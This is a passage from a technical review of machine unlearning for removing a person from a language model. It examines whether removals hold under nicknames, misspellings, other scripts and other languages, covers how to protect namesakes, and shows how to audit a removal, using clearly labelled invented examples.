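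Applying this to names requires an assumption, since each invented person had only one name. Suppose Zhuravlyova's removal request gives her full first name, Yekaterina, but most web pages call her Katya. If the model has learned a separate link between "Katya Zhuravlyova" and her birthplace, that link is probably the stronger one, and the removal has trained against the weaker one. More training on "Yekaterina" might not help, because none of the examples target the stronger link.

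If the model instead shares its knowledge between her names, the total number of pages about her should matter more than the frequency of any one form, and all the forms should become harder to forget as she becomes better known. Nishida and colleagues' results for Pythia-12B fit this assumption better, while those for the largest OLMo 2 model fit separate links somewhat better. Neither model had undergone unlearning.

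Krishnan and colleagues found that rare facts are easier to forget when the forget set contains them. This doesn't mean a developer can ignore rare forms of a name, because a rare nickname usually isn't in the forget set. Whether the model forgets the nickname then depends on whether forgetting spreads from the canonical name, which they didn't test.

### Misspelled names

None of these experiments tests an unlearned model with a misspelled version of a person's name, so they don't measure how much the model still recalls under misspellings. Other results allow some cautious inferences.

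Wang and colleagues used misspelled names in training but not in testing. Their removal method, PerMU, alters the name in a question until the model no longer gives the answer, then trains the model to respond to the original question in roughly the same way. One version of PerMU deletes, changes or adds letters in the name, and another adds random noise to the vectors of the name's tokens.

For two invented authors from the TOFU benchmark, the letter version lowered the overlap between Llama 2 7B's replies and the correct answers to 19%, compared with 30% for the noise version. For ten authors, the overlap was 30% with the letter version and 34% with the noise version. The model probably didn't recognize many of the altered names, since the letter version would hardly have worked if the model had reliably recalled the facts under those names.

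This may not apply to real people. A model learns about TOFU's invented authors from a small set of examples with consistent spelling, whereas it has probably seen many misspellings of a celebrity's name. A private individual who appears on only a few web pages is closer to the invented authors, and many misspellings of their name may not retrieve the facts. That protects the person a little, but the protection doesn't come from the removal and could disappear in a later model that handles typing errors better.

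The risk comes from misspellings that the model only partly corrects, because the result may be close enough to the canonical name to retrieve the facts but different enough that the removal doesn't affect it.

An invented example shows how much depends on the number of such misspellings. An auditor asks one question under each of 100 misspellings:

| How the model handles the misspelling | Number of misspellings | Correct before removal | Correct after removal |
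|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs it fully | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| Repairs it in part | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| Doesn't recognize it | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 22 |

The overall reduction is 1 − 22 ÷ 65, or 0.66, although it is 0.95 on the misspellings that the model fully repairs. If the model partly repaired only 10 misspellings, and 8 of those still worked after the removal, the overall reduction would be 0.80. An auditor who skipped the baseline would see 78 failures out of 100 and might attribute them all to the removal, including the 35 misspellings that never worked.

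Results on aliases and alternative tokenizations cannot supply the missing numbers for misspellings. ERUF's reduction of 0.75 under aliases was measured on famous musicians, with a metric that counts names as well as facts. In Baser and colleagues' tests, 38.6% of old answers survived re-splitting, but every letter in those questions was correct. Misspellings could raise that share by taking the name further from the one the developer edited, or lower it by preventing the model from retrieving the facts at all.

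## Names in other scripts and in romanized spelling

A misspelled name keeps most of its letters, which the model can use to recover the original, but a name in another script keeps none of them. Whether a removal trained on "Yekaterina Zhuravlyova" also holds for "Екатерина Журавлёва" therefore depends on how far the model has learned to connect the two strings.

### Why another script means other tokens

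Tokenizers match exact characters. The Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" look identical but are different characters to a computer, so a merge learned for one never applies to the other. Many tokenizers work on bytes, the small units in which computers store text, but this creates no overlap either. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two, and a letter in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, three. The bytes for Latin letters never occur inside the longer codes, so "Zhuravlyova", with 11 bytes, and "Журавлёва", with 18, have none in common.

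Romanization, or writing a name in Latin letters, restores some shared tokens but rarely gives a single spelling. The first letter of Екатерина can become "Ye" or "E". The ё in the surname becomes "yo" if the writer follows the pronunciation and "e" if they follow Russian print, which usually omits the two dots, so the same woman can appear as Zhuravlyova or Zhuravleva. Other languages have their own conventions, so a German newspaper might write Jekaterina Schurawljowa and a French one Iekaterina Jouravliova.

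Romanization can also give different names the same spelling. The Chinese names 张伟 and 章伟 both become Zhang Wei, so an auditor should flag a romanized Chinese name as possibly referring to someone else.

A name can change when it is written in another script and then romanized. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, give a test question about the invented author Kalkidan Abera. Her name is काल्किदान अबेरा in the Hindi version and Kālkidān Aberā in the romanized Hindi version, which has vowel marks that the English spelling lacks.

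### Training in one script and testing in the other

In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) translated TOFU's questions and answers about invented authors into Hindi and Chinese and made a romanized copy of each translation. They removed a tenth of these invented authors using each form separately, and each time tested the model on both forms.

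Lizzo and Heck's score is the p-value of TOFU's statistical test, which compares the unlearned model with a reference model. They count anything above 0.1 as success. They describe the reference as the original model, but the original models score close to zero, so the reference is presumably TOFU's usual one, which was not trained on the forgotten authors.

The scores match those the researchers report elsewhere for UNLEARN, their earlier method, which finds the directions in the weights that encode the forget set and removes them. Of the seven methods they compared, only UNLEARN passed the test when they trained in English and tested in Spanish, or the reverse.

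| Model and language | Trained on original script, tested on original | Trained on original script, tested on romanized | Trained on romanized, tested on original script | Trained on romanized, tested on romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23, Hindi | 0.194 | 0.156 | 0.178 | 0.210 |
| Llama 4, Hindi | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.085 or 0.285 | 0.267 |
| Aya 23, Chinese | 0.124 | 0.085 | 0.116 | 0.184 |
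| Magistral, Chinese | 0.181 | 0.092 | 0.127 | 0.219 |

Every removal passed when tested in the form used for training. When tested in a different form, five of the eight passed and two failed. Both failures were trained on Chinese characters and tested on romanized Chinese. The remaining result is unclear because Lizzo and Heck report it as 0.085 in two tables and 0.285 in a third.

These scores don't measure how much the model forgot, so 0.178 isn't evidence of more forgetting than 0.156. Some of the apparent success may also be general damage to the model. When Aya 23 unlearned the authors in romanized Hindi, its Devanagari score on abilities it should have kept fell from 0.393 to 0.315.

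Script also affected transfer between English and Hindi. In Aya 23, removal in English carried over to romanized Hindi (0.149) but not to Devanagari (0.040). Removal in romanized Hindi carried over to English (0.134), while removal in Devanagari did not (0.008). In Llama 4, removal in English failed to carry over to either form of Hindi, and there was almost no gap between the two.

Lizzo and Heck conclude that a model stores a fact mostly in directions that all languages share, with smaller parts tied to each language and script. Removing only the shared directions made the model forget the targeted authors in every language, while removing only the directions specific to one language made it forget them in that language alone.

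Skow and colleagues obtained a much worse result for Hindi using SimNPO and RMU. They kept the answers in Devanagari and changed only the script of the questions. Removal was weak whenever the test questions were in a different script from the training questions, whether training used Devanagari or romanized Hindi. The average difference corresponds to the right answer becoming about 420 times less likely with matching scripts than with different ones for SimNPO, and about 3,900 times less likely for RMU. In one example, after training on romanized questions, the probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 for the romanized question, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same question in Devanagari.

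The most likely reason for the disagreement is the choice of method, since UNLEARN targets what the languages share and the other two methods do not. This is a guess, because the two studies also used different models and measures. If the romanized questions resemble Skow and colleagues' example, neither result covers the Hindi that people type on their phones. That example uses the vowel marks of scholarly transliteration, and everyday spelling would be a third form.

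### Removing someone in one language and asking in another

Skow and colleagues' main experiment covers 174 combinations of language and script. They taught three small models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B) about invented authors in one language at a time, using 27 languages. They then removed a tenth of the authors in that same language and asked about them in all the others. To make the methods comparable, they stopped each removal once it had closed about 95% of the gap to a reference model that had never learned those authors. For every other combination of question and answer language, which they call a route, they computed:

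*remaining access = (probability after removal − probability in the reference model) ÷ (probability before removal − probability in the reference model)*

The probability is that of the correct answer. A value of 0 means that the model is no more likely to give the answer than the reference model, and 1 means that the removal had no effect. Fewer than 20% of the alternative routes closed as fully as the trained one. The averages by method, where the amount removed is one minus the remaining access, show where the gaps are:

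| Method | Removed in the trained language | Removed when only the question changes language | Removed when question and answer change language | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97% | 91% | 82% | 30% | 49% |
| GradDiff | 100% | 96% | 111% | 71% | 26% |
| RMU | 100% | 91% | 64% | 18% | 75% |

GradDiff's 111% means that it pushed the correct answer below the reference model's level, further than a true removal would. Its 71% is hard to reconcile with the overall figure of under 20%, although the overall figure uses a stricter standard than 90%. The RMU results are the most worrying for someone whose name appears in Cyrillic on many pages. In 27 of the 70 models that Skow and colleagues compared, more access remained in Russian than in any other language.

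In that experiment, each model had learned the authors in only one language. Zhuravlyova would be a harder case, because the web has pages about her in both Russian and English. Skow and colleagues also taught models the same authors in six languages, then used SimNPO to remove them in only one. Removing them in English worked best in eight of nine setups, but it still left 64% to 77% of the access in the other five languages.

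### Shared script and the direction of transfer

Skow and colleagues' averages don't separate the effect of script from that of language. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) uses languages that make it possible to separate the two. German shares both a script and a language family with English, Turkish shares only the script, Russian only the family, and Chinese neither.

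They taught Qwen2.5-7B about the TOFU authors in one language, then removed two authors with DPO, which trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer. Scores out of 100 reflect how well the replies agreed with the correct answers. These are the results when they trained the removal in English and tested it in the language in which the model had learned the facts:

| Language of the facts | Script shared with English? | Family shared with English? | Score before removal | Change after removal in English |
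|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Yes | Yes | 90 | −41 |
| Turkish | Yes | No | 99 | −55 |
| Russian | No | Yes | 95 | −10 |
| Chinese | No | No | 82 | 0 |

Script seems to matter more than language family here. Xiang and colleagues say that transfer is strongest when languages share both, but Turkish lost more than German. The comparison they highlight for the script effect is weaker than the one in the table, because removal in Turkish lowered English scores by 16 points and removal in Chinese by 7, with overlapping margins of error.

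German and Turkish texts normally keep a foreign name in its Latin spelling, while Russian and Chinese texts rewrite it in their own scripts. Unlearning in English may therefore have carried over to Turkish partly because the author's name was the same string in both languages. Xiang and colleagues didn't test this, and Turkish also shares other tokens with English.

How much a removal affects answers in another language also depends on which language it was done in. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, taught Llama 3.1 8B facts about recent events, such as hurricanes, in ten languages and then removed them in one language at a time. Before removal, the overlap between the model's replies and the correct answers averaged about 0.8. With the GradDiff method, the overlap was 0.519 for English questions after a removal in Bengali, and 0.009 for Bengali questions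 after a removal in English.

This result suggests that it is best to train in English, but part of the 0.009 may come from general damage, because GradDiff also lowered the average score for related facts that the model should have kept from about 0.8 to below 0.3. Still, the direction agrees with the experiments of Xiang and colleagues, in which forgetting tended to spread more strongly from English and Chinese, the languages with the most training data, than from German, Russian or Turkish.

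Over-forgetting can also spread across languages. Shao and colleagues included related facts in the retain set, but only in the language used for unlearning. With NPO, the average score for those facts stayed at 0.74 in that language and fell to 0.39 in the others. An English retain set may therefore fail to protect what the model knows in Russian about someone with a similar name.

### Choosing which languages to train on

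Training the removal in every language would seem the obvious fix, but it has a cost. Skow and colleagues compared three options across nine models that had learned the authors in six languages:

| Languages used for the removal | Replies that disclose the full answer | Replies that are gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% |
| Best three, chosen in hindsight | 19.6% | 12.9% |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% |

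Three languages gave most of the benefit of six. A developer can't choose them in hindsight, though, so Skow and colleagues built COVER, a method that predicts which ones will cover the rest. It needs no forget examples in the languages left out. Instead, it uses harmless examples from the retain set, translated into each language, and compares the model's hidden states at the end of the prompt, averaged over the layers. For a source language *s* and another language *t*:

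*margin = similarity between an example in s and its translation in t − similarity between that example and the closest unrelated example in t*

A large margin means that the model represents the two versions as the same question, so forgetting in *s* should carry over to *t*. The subtraction corrects for the similarity that even unrelated texts show. For each possible set of three source languages, the simple version of COVER finds the best margin available for every remaining language and averages them:

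*coverage = average, over the remaining languages, of the largest margin from any source language in the set*

COVER then picks the set of languages with the highest coverage. The full version feeds several summaries of the margins into a small scoring model, which Skow and colleagues fitted to the results of earlier removals. Considering the set as a whole avoids choosing three languages that all cover the same neighbours. After training on the three languages that worked best individually, Llama disclosed the full answer in 32.4% of replies, compared with 25.7% after training on COVER's choice. Qwen showed no difference between the two.

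COVER reduced the average remaining access in the untrained languages by 7.8% to 27.3%, compared with the average over all 20 possible sets of three languages. The 7.8% figure is uncertain because it comes from one removal in Llama, where the gain was smaller than its variation between training runs and reusing the best set from an earlier removal worked about three times as well.

Even with COVER's choice, 27% to 45% of the access remained in the untrained languages. The gains were even smaller on real news articles with human translations. When the prompts began at the start of an article, COVER reduced the remaining access by 6.1% in Aya and 2.6% in Qwen.

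A developer who has to remove Zhuravlyova shouldn't expect training in a few well-chosen languages to work for the rest. COVER is more useful for deciding which languages to spend a limited translation budget on, and the developer still has to test each language that matters to the person.

### Testing the name by itself

All four studies change the language or the script of the whole question. When Skow and colleagues switch from romanized Hindi to Devanagari, they change the spelling of the author's name and also of the words for "tell me", "genre" and "writes". If the removal fails, the cause may be the name or any of the other words. The studies therefore don't show what happens when someone pastes a Cyrillic name from a Russian website into an English question.

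To isolate the name, an auditor can keep the question in English and change only the spelling of the name, as in "Where was Екатерина Журавлёва born?" A Russian question containing the Latin name isolates the language in the same way. None of the four studies reports this comparison among its main results. The following numbers are invented and show how to read one, with twenty questions in each row:

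| Language of the question | Form of the name | Correct before removal | Correct after removal | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yekaterina Zhuravlyova | 18 | 1 | 0.94 |
| English | Ekaterina Zhuravleva | 11 | 3 | 0.73 |
| English | Екатерина Журавлёва | 9 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Russian | Yekaterina Zhuravlyova | 14 | 3 | 0.79 |
| Russian | Екатерина Журавлёва | 16 | 12 | 0.25 |

In this example, changing only the language of the question lowers the reduction from 0.94 to 0.79, while changing only the script of the name lowers it to 0.33. The script of the name is the main problem, and translating the forget set into Russian while keeping the name in Latin script would not address it.

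A model that sees a Cyrillic name may reply "Казань" instead of "Kazan", so the auditor needs to accept the right answer in either script. The earlier precautions against lucky guesses and confusion with the athlete who shares Zhuravlyova's Russian name also apply.

A researcher who runs the test on invented people has to train the model on each person under both spellings, or the Cyrillic name will have no usable baseline.

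Unlearning may cover a Cyrillic name in an English question more easily than a question entirely in Russian. Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning changed hidden states mainly in the later layers, where the model turns what it has retrieved into words of a particular language. An English question with a Cyrillic name still leads to an English answer, so it should pass through the same altered layers as the canonical question. But they also found that the change mostly suppressed the knowledge. By reversing the change, they recovered about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, so a Cyrillic name would only have to weaken the suppression for the facts to return.

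## Adding name variants to the training data and protecting people with similar names

If some forms of Zhuravlyova's name still elicit facts about her, a developer can keep training on the canonical name alone, perhaps with more varied questions, or add a sample of name variants to the forget set. Another option is to switch to a method that acts on the model's representation of her, which in theory should work for any form of her name.

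Training on the canonical name alone takes the least work and puts the fewest other people at risk, because no shared nickname enters the forget set. It is enough if the model connects the variants to the canonical name before the layers that the removal changes. Otherwise, the developer has to add variants. Repeating a localized edit on the tokenizations it had missed removed most of the remaining access to the information, and unlearning in several languages left less access than unlearning in one, but both damaged the model more. A sample of misspellings can't include all of the roughly 325,000 with one error in each word, so it only helps if the forgetting spreads to forms outside the sample.

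### Asking for the same fact in several ways

In July 2026, Peleg and colleagues published SUITE, a test and training set for removing specific topics. It has 25 facts on each of four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. SUITE tests each fact with three kinds of question. A direct question names the topic, as in "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" A reverse question gives the fact and asks which shuttle it describes. An indirect question refers to the topic without naming it, for example by giving the date of the disaster.

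Models train on the direct and reverse questions, and the indirect ones appear only in the test. Different language models wrote the training and test rewordings, 15 for each question, so a model can't pass by matching the phrasing to its training data.

A fact counts as forgotten only if no question reveals it, which is a strict rule. If each of 45 questions had an independent 2% chance of revealing a fact, at least one would reveal it in 60% of cases (1 − 0.98^45).

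SUITE also sorts the knowledge a model should keep into tiers by its distance from the topic. For the Challenger disaster, tier 0 covers other facts about the shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. Tier 1 covers the Columbia disaster, and tier 15 covers the International Space Station. Tiers 11 to 15 appear only in the test. Three more groups of questions check what the model retains. One covers general knowledge, and another uses the same sentence pattern with a different subject, such as Usain Bolt's time over 100 metres. The third, called lexical questions, uses words from the topic in another context, such as the ocean trench Challenger Deep.

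For comparison, the researchers built LKF*, a narrower training set modelled on an earlier benchmark, LKF. It contains only direct questions, and its retain questions come only from tiers 1 to 5. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on each set and tested all the resulting models with SUITE. Besides familiar methods, they tested PDU, which treats removal as a constrained optimization problem, and two methods that train the model to give a fixed refusal, JensUn and their own JensUn++.

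| Method | Facts revealed by direct questions, LKF* training | Facts revealed by any question, LKF* training | Facts revealed by any question, SUITE training | Retain questions correct, LKF* training | Retain questions correct, SUITE training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 92% | 100% | 100% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 16% | 4% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| JensUn | 0% | 12% | 0% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
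| NPO | 16% | 96% | 12% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
| PDU | 12% | 92% | 36% | 39.5% | 46.8% |
| RMU | 4% | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 49.8% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 4% | 0% | 47.1% | 50.5% |

An auditor who asked only direct questions would have judged all six removals at least fairly successful. But after removal with NPO, PDU or RMU, other questions could still elicit nearly all the facts.

Training on SUITE fixed most of this without a much larger forget set (450 examples for this topic, compared with 400 in LKF*). Only 75 of the 450 are reverse questions, yet the share of facts that reverse questions revealed fell from 92% to 0% with NPO and from 92% to 24% with PDU. If name variants behave like question types, a modest share of variants in the forget set could also have a large effect, but SUITE's training data did not vary the names.

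Extra examples don't help every method. After RMU training that included the reverse questions, those questions still revealed 96% of the facts. Raising the learning rate tenfold left 76% of the facts recoverable with at least one question and reduced accuracy on the retain questions to 18.8%.

The comparison probably makes SUITE look better than it is. The researchers tuned each method on the Challenger topic using SUITE's test scores, and GradDiff's learning rate was ten times lower in the SUITE run than in the LKF* run, which may explain much of its improvement on retain questions. The run in which the same model unlearned all four topics in sequence is a fairer test, because the researchers had tuned the methods on only one of them. In that run, the share of facts that the model revealed in answer to at least one question fell from 95% to 38% with GradDiff, 33% with PDU, 29% with NPO,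 14% with JensUn and 3% with JensUn++.

The best argument for training on the canonical name alone comes from the same run. Peleg and colleagues also altered the direct questions in ten ways absent from the training data, such as random capital letters, symbols in place of letters, and translation into French or Spanish. The original model revealed 64% of the facts in response to at least one altered version. After unlearning, this fell to 10% with GradDiff, 5% with PDU, 3% with NPO, 2% with JensUn and 0% with JensUn++.

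Some altered spellings therefore don't need their own training examples, at least with a strong method and varied questions. But the figures combine all ten alterations, so they don't show the baseline or residual recall for random capitals alone. The run also left out RMU, the method for which capitals are the greatest concern.

### One word with and without its capital

To see what triggers the removal, the researchers used ten harmless questions from the lexical group, such as which carmaker produces the Challenger. They asked the models trained on LKF* each question twice, once with "Challenger" and once with "challenger".

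RMU's output depended on the exact token. It produced gibberish for all ten capitalized questions and readable, though often wrong, answers to the lowercase ones. It correctly answered "Dodge" to the lowercase question about the car. JensUn, which had learned to reply "No idea", put "No" into six of its capitalized answers and two of its lowercase ones. GradDiff's answers were poor in both forms. NPO rarely produced gibberish but brought up the shuttle disaster in two answers. PDU and JensUn++ answered fluently in both forms, although PDU's fluency means less because it had removed so little.

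An RMU removal trained on "Yekaterina Zhuravlyova" might have no effect on "yekaterina zhuravlyova", which is how many people would type the name. It might also disrupt harmless questions that contain the capitalized tokens, including questions about other people.

The evidence for this is limited to ten questions about one word in one small model. None of them asked for a forgotten fact in lowercase, so they show where RMU's disruption occurs but not whether the facts come back. Capitalization also affects the original model, which knew that HMS Challenger gave Challenger Deep its name but answered "Trieste" when the question had a lowercase "c". A developer who uses RMU has good reason to add a lowercase copy of the name to the forget set if the original model recognizes that spelling.

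### Varied wording and varied questions

A second study found RMU much less sensitive to surface changes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, used RMU and NPO to remove hazardous knowledge from the model Zephyr-7B, working from imperfect versions of the forget text. One version had random tokens hidden, another was rewritten by a language model, and a third was rewritten with a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies machine-written text. Rewriting, watermarking and hiding up to about 30% of the tokens all made little difference. The researchers conclude that unlearning depends more on the meaning of the text than on its surface wording.

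This doesn't contradict the "Challenger" result, because "Challenger" altered the training text and tested on clean questions, whereas the capitalization test altered the questions. "Challenger" also explains the robustness by noting that the most important terms usually survive a rewrite. In a forget set about Zhuravlyova, the most important term is her name, which an ordinary rewrite leaves unchanged. Asking a language model to paraphrase the forget set is therefore unlikely to cover the variants unless the developer also tells it to change the name.

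The form of the question matters more than its wording. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, removed 200 famous people from Llama 3 8B and measured the probability of the correct answer. Gradient ascent and NPO trained on biographical text, while refusal training and DPO trained on questions and answers. The table shows the relative drop in that probability:

| Method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Answer spelled letter by letter | Direct questions about other subjects |
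|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% | 8% |
| NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% | 6% |
| Refusal training | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| DPO | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% | 33% |

Multiple choice makes the methods look slightly worse than they are. With four options, random guessing would still put about a quarter of the probability on the right letter, so the largest possible drop is about 65%. But the drops of 4% to 20% are far below that.

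Refusal training affected questions about other subjects (48%) almost as much as questions about the people it was supposed to remove (58%). The model seems to have learned to refuse a type of question, which would harm answers about both namesakes and unrelated people. Adding name variants would not fix this, because every new example would also be a question followed by a refusal.

The study may have tested name variants by accident. In its printed example, the training text and the direct question use "Stephen King", while the fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions use "Stephen Edwin King". The longer name could therefore account for some of the difference between question types, and the study doesn't separate the effect of the name from that of the question type.

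### Acting on the person instead of the question

To avoid depending on the form of the question, Ye and colleagues propose ROCR, a localized edit that redirects one person's name to another person. In their example, the edited model treats Stephen King as Donald Trump and calls him a businessman and the 45th president.

Like ROME, ROCR changes a feed-forward block so that the key for the name produces a new value, which moves the hidden state from the first person to the second. Like AlphaEdit, it avoids changing directions that the model uses for other text. Ye and colleagues estimate these directions from 100,000 Wikipedia entries.

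ROCR took 21 seconds on average, compared with about 13 minutes for NPO. In Llama 3, the probability of the correct answer fell by 71% on direct questions, 60% on fill-in-the-blank questions, 24% on multiple choice and 29% on letter-by-letter answers. It fell by only 3% on direct questions about other subjects. ROCR also beat the other methods on direct and multiple-choice questions in Mistral 7B, but NPO did better on fill-in-the-blank questions.

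These results concern different questions about one name. Whether ROCR also covers different names can be estimated from its formula, using the same approach as for earlier localized edits. If *k∗* is the key for the canonical name, *k′* is the key for another name and *P* removes the protected directions, the share of the redirection that reaches the other name is:

*share = (k∗ · Pk′) ÷ (1 + k∗ · Pk∗)*

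ROCR's edit still works when a new question mentions Stephen King, because the key at the end of his name stays almost the same. A nickname or misspelling can produce a different key, so the edit may only partly apply.

The formula also implies a problem with namesakes. Suppose the developer repeats the edit for "Ekaterina Zhuravleva", the spelling the athlete uses. If both women have the same key at the last token of the name, *k′* equals *k∗* and the model redirects both. To protect the athlete, the developer could add her key to the protected ones, but *P* would then remove that key, *Pk∗* would be zero, and the edit would do nothing for either woman.

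Redirection also has a cost for the person who asked to be removed, because the model may state somebody else's biography as hers.

### How the model first learned about the person

The original training data also affects how well a removal works. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught language models facts about invented people and varied only the text from which the models learned them. They then removed some of the facts with gradient ascent or with task vectors. The task vector method trains a copy of the model until it overfits the forget set, then moves the original in the opposite direction:

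*new weights = original weights − α × (overfitted weights − original weights)*

Here, α sets the strength of the removal. The researchers scored each method on how well it removed the target facts while keeping the others. A score of 0.5 means both sets of facts disappeared at the same rate.

Facts the model had learned from three wordings were harder to remove than facts it had learned from one. Removal became easier when only the facts to be kept had three wordings. It also became easier when all the facts had three, perhaps because varied text leads the model to organize its knowledge more clearly. The study did not vary the names, but someone who appears online as Yekaterina, Katya and Ekaterina probably also appears in more varied text, which could make facts about her harder to remove than facts about someone with one spelling and one profile page.

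Unlearning worked worst when the models had learned from paragraphs containing several facts and only one or a few were removed from each paragraph. These cases scored close to 0.5 in almost every setting. Removing everything in a paragraph worked better, as did removing a single fact that had its own sentence. An example paragraph describes Richard Perry and his children Reid, Reed, Raymond and Quentin, who share his surname. If the model learned about Zhuravlyova from a page about her family, or from a list of people with her name, the developer may find it hard to remove information about her without affecting the others.

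A developer can't change the data a finished model was trained on. But a company that fine-tunes a model on its own records can write a separate passage about each person, which should make later removal easier.

### Who else gets forgotten

Zhuravlyova shares her full name with the athlete under one spelling and in Cyrillic. She shares her surname with other families and her first name with millions of women, many of whom are also nicknamed Katya. Over-forgetting can affect any of these people, because the forget set contains the shared tokens and the model may never see them in a retain example.

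The closest evidence in SUITE comes from its lexical questions, which are about things called Challenger, not a second person with the same name. The original Llama model got 70% of them right. After training on LKF*, accuracy was 42% with GradDiff, 56% with RMU, 58% with NPO, 64% with JensUn and PDU, and still 70% with JensUn++. On questions about other facts concerning the shuttle itself, accuracy fell from 44% to zero with GradDiff, JensUn, RMU and JensUn++. A namesake's facts probably fall between these two cases, since they share the name but concern somebody else.

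With SUITE's retain set, JensUn++ still scored 36% on the questions about the shuttle. The results for the two celebrities show that this protection depends on the method. The goal in SUITE was to remove what the model knew about Steve Jobs's illness but keep what it knew about his career. After all four removals in sequence, accuracy on questions about his career was still 52% with JensUn++ but had fallen to 28% with GradDiff and NPO. For Britney Spears's songs and videos, accuracy fell from 36% to 32% with JensUn++ and to 16% with the other two.

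A retain set doesn't need a separate group of questions for every shared word. JensUn++ scored 62% on the lexical test with the lexical questions in SUITE's training set and 68% without them. Peleg and colleagues suggest this is because the other questions about the shuttle already contained the word "Challenger". For names, this suggests that each shared name only needs to appear somewhere in the retain set in connection with another person.

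### A small retain set for Zhuravlyova

SUITE also matches each forget question with a retain question of the same form, so that the model can't use the sentence pattern to decide when to forget. Without this pairing, the share of facts revealed after SUITE training rose from 4% to 40% with GradDiff, from 12% to 28% with NPO and from 36% to 72% with PDU. GradDiff, NPO and PDU retained slightly more knowledge without pairing, while JensUn and JensUn++ retained slightly less. Pairing therefore helped models forget in this test, and is a reasonable but less certain way to protect namesakes.

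Suppose Zhuravlyova is a translator and the developer wants to add six forms of her name to the training data. Everyone in the table is invented, and the original model knows the facts about the namesakes.

| Added form | Question that the model should refuse | Paired question that it should still answer | People protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| yekaterina zhuravlyova | where was yekaterina zhuravlyova born? | where was yekaterina morozova born? (Tula) | Others called Yekaterina, without capitals |
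| Yekatarina Zhuravlyova | Where was Yekatarina Zhuravlyova born? | Where was Yekatarina Morozova born? (Tula) | Others whose first name has the same misspelling |
| Katya Zhuravlyova | What is Katya Zhuravlyova's job? | What is Katya Orlova's job? (Singer) | Others with the nickname |
| Ekaterina Zhuravleva | Where was the translator Ekaterina Zhuravleva born? | Where was the athlete Ekaterina Zhuravleva born? (Perm) | The athlete |
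| Екатерина Журавлёва | Where was the translator Екатерина Журавлёва born? | Where was the athlete Екатерина Журавлёва born? (Perm) | The athlete, in Cyrillic |
| Zhuravlyova | Where was the translator Zhuravlyova born? | Where was the chemist Zhuravlyova born? (Omsk) | Others with the surname |

In the first three rows, the paired questions differ only in the surname, so the model has to learn that the first name alone isn't a reason to refuse. In the last three, they differ only in the occupation. The list leaves out the bare nickname "Katya" because it would be unlikely to lead anyone to this woman's facts, and training the model to refuse questions about "Katya" would affect every other Katya.

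The question "Where was Ekaterina Zhuravleva born?" doesn't mention an occupation, so it could refer to the athlete or the translator. The developer would probably like the model to answer with the athlete's birthplace. But JensUn++ protects retain questions by keeping the model's original output, which may be the translator's birthplace. In that case, putting the question in the retain set would preserve the fact that the developer is trying to remove. Methods that train on written answers, such as GradDiff, can use the question if the developer supplies the athlete's birthplace.

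Each paired answer should be one that the original model already gives. If that model has no information about a namesake, there is none for unlearning to damage, and training on a newly written answer would add information about someone who did not ask to be included.

In SUITE, one in six forget examples was a reverse question, which is a rough guide to how many name-variant examples to include. If the developer writes 20 questions under the canonical name in 15 wordings each, that makes 300 examples. Ten more for each of the six added forms bring the total to 360, so one in six uses a variant. Each of those 60 needs a paired retain question in addition to the general retain set. Nobody has shown that this proportion works for name variants, so the developer may need to add more examples for forms that still reveal facts, and more namesakes where the model has started to refuse too much.

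## Testing whether the person is gone under every form of the name

A developer checking whether a removal worked and an auditor checking the developer's claim can run the same test. They ask the original model and the changed one the same questions about the person, under every form of the name on the list, and compare the answers. They should choose the facts, the forms and the pass mark before they see any answers from the changed model, since they may otherwise be tempted to drop a nickname after the model fails on it.

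### Choosing facts and forms

A fact belongs in the test only if the original model knew it. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, selected 200 such facts for each model they studied. They took statements from YAGO3-10, a database drawn mainly from Wikipedia and Wikidata, and had the model answer each one with "Yes", "No" or "Unknown". They kept a statement if the model chose "Yes" with enough confidence, which they measured by the entropy of the three probabilities:

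*entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p over the three answers)*

The entropy is 0 if one of the three answers gets all the probability and about 1.58 if each gets a third. They set the limit at 1, the entropy of a model that splits its probability evenly between "Yes" and one other answer. They also used 370 true and 370 false statements to rescale the probabilities to match how often the model was right.

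An auditor who asks open questions can use a simpler filter and keep every fact that the original model gets right under at least one form of the name. But suppose the model gives Zhuravlyova's birthplace correctly half the time. If the auditor selects the fact because of one right answer and counts that answer towards baseline recall, the model has an even chance of missing it next time even if unlearning had no effect, and the miss will look like forgetting. It is safer to select facts with one wording of the question and measure baseline recall with another.

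Questions with easily guessed answers are poor tests. Most models would guess from her name that Zhuravlyova is Russian, so it is better to ask for the title of a book she translated.

The auditor samples each type of name variant separately and keeps the results separate, as *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* does for aliases. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, also reports each family of questions separately, because a model that seems to have forgotten the person when asked one way may still remember them when asked another.

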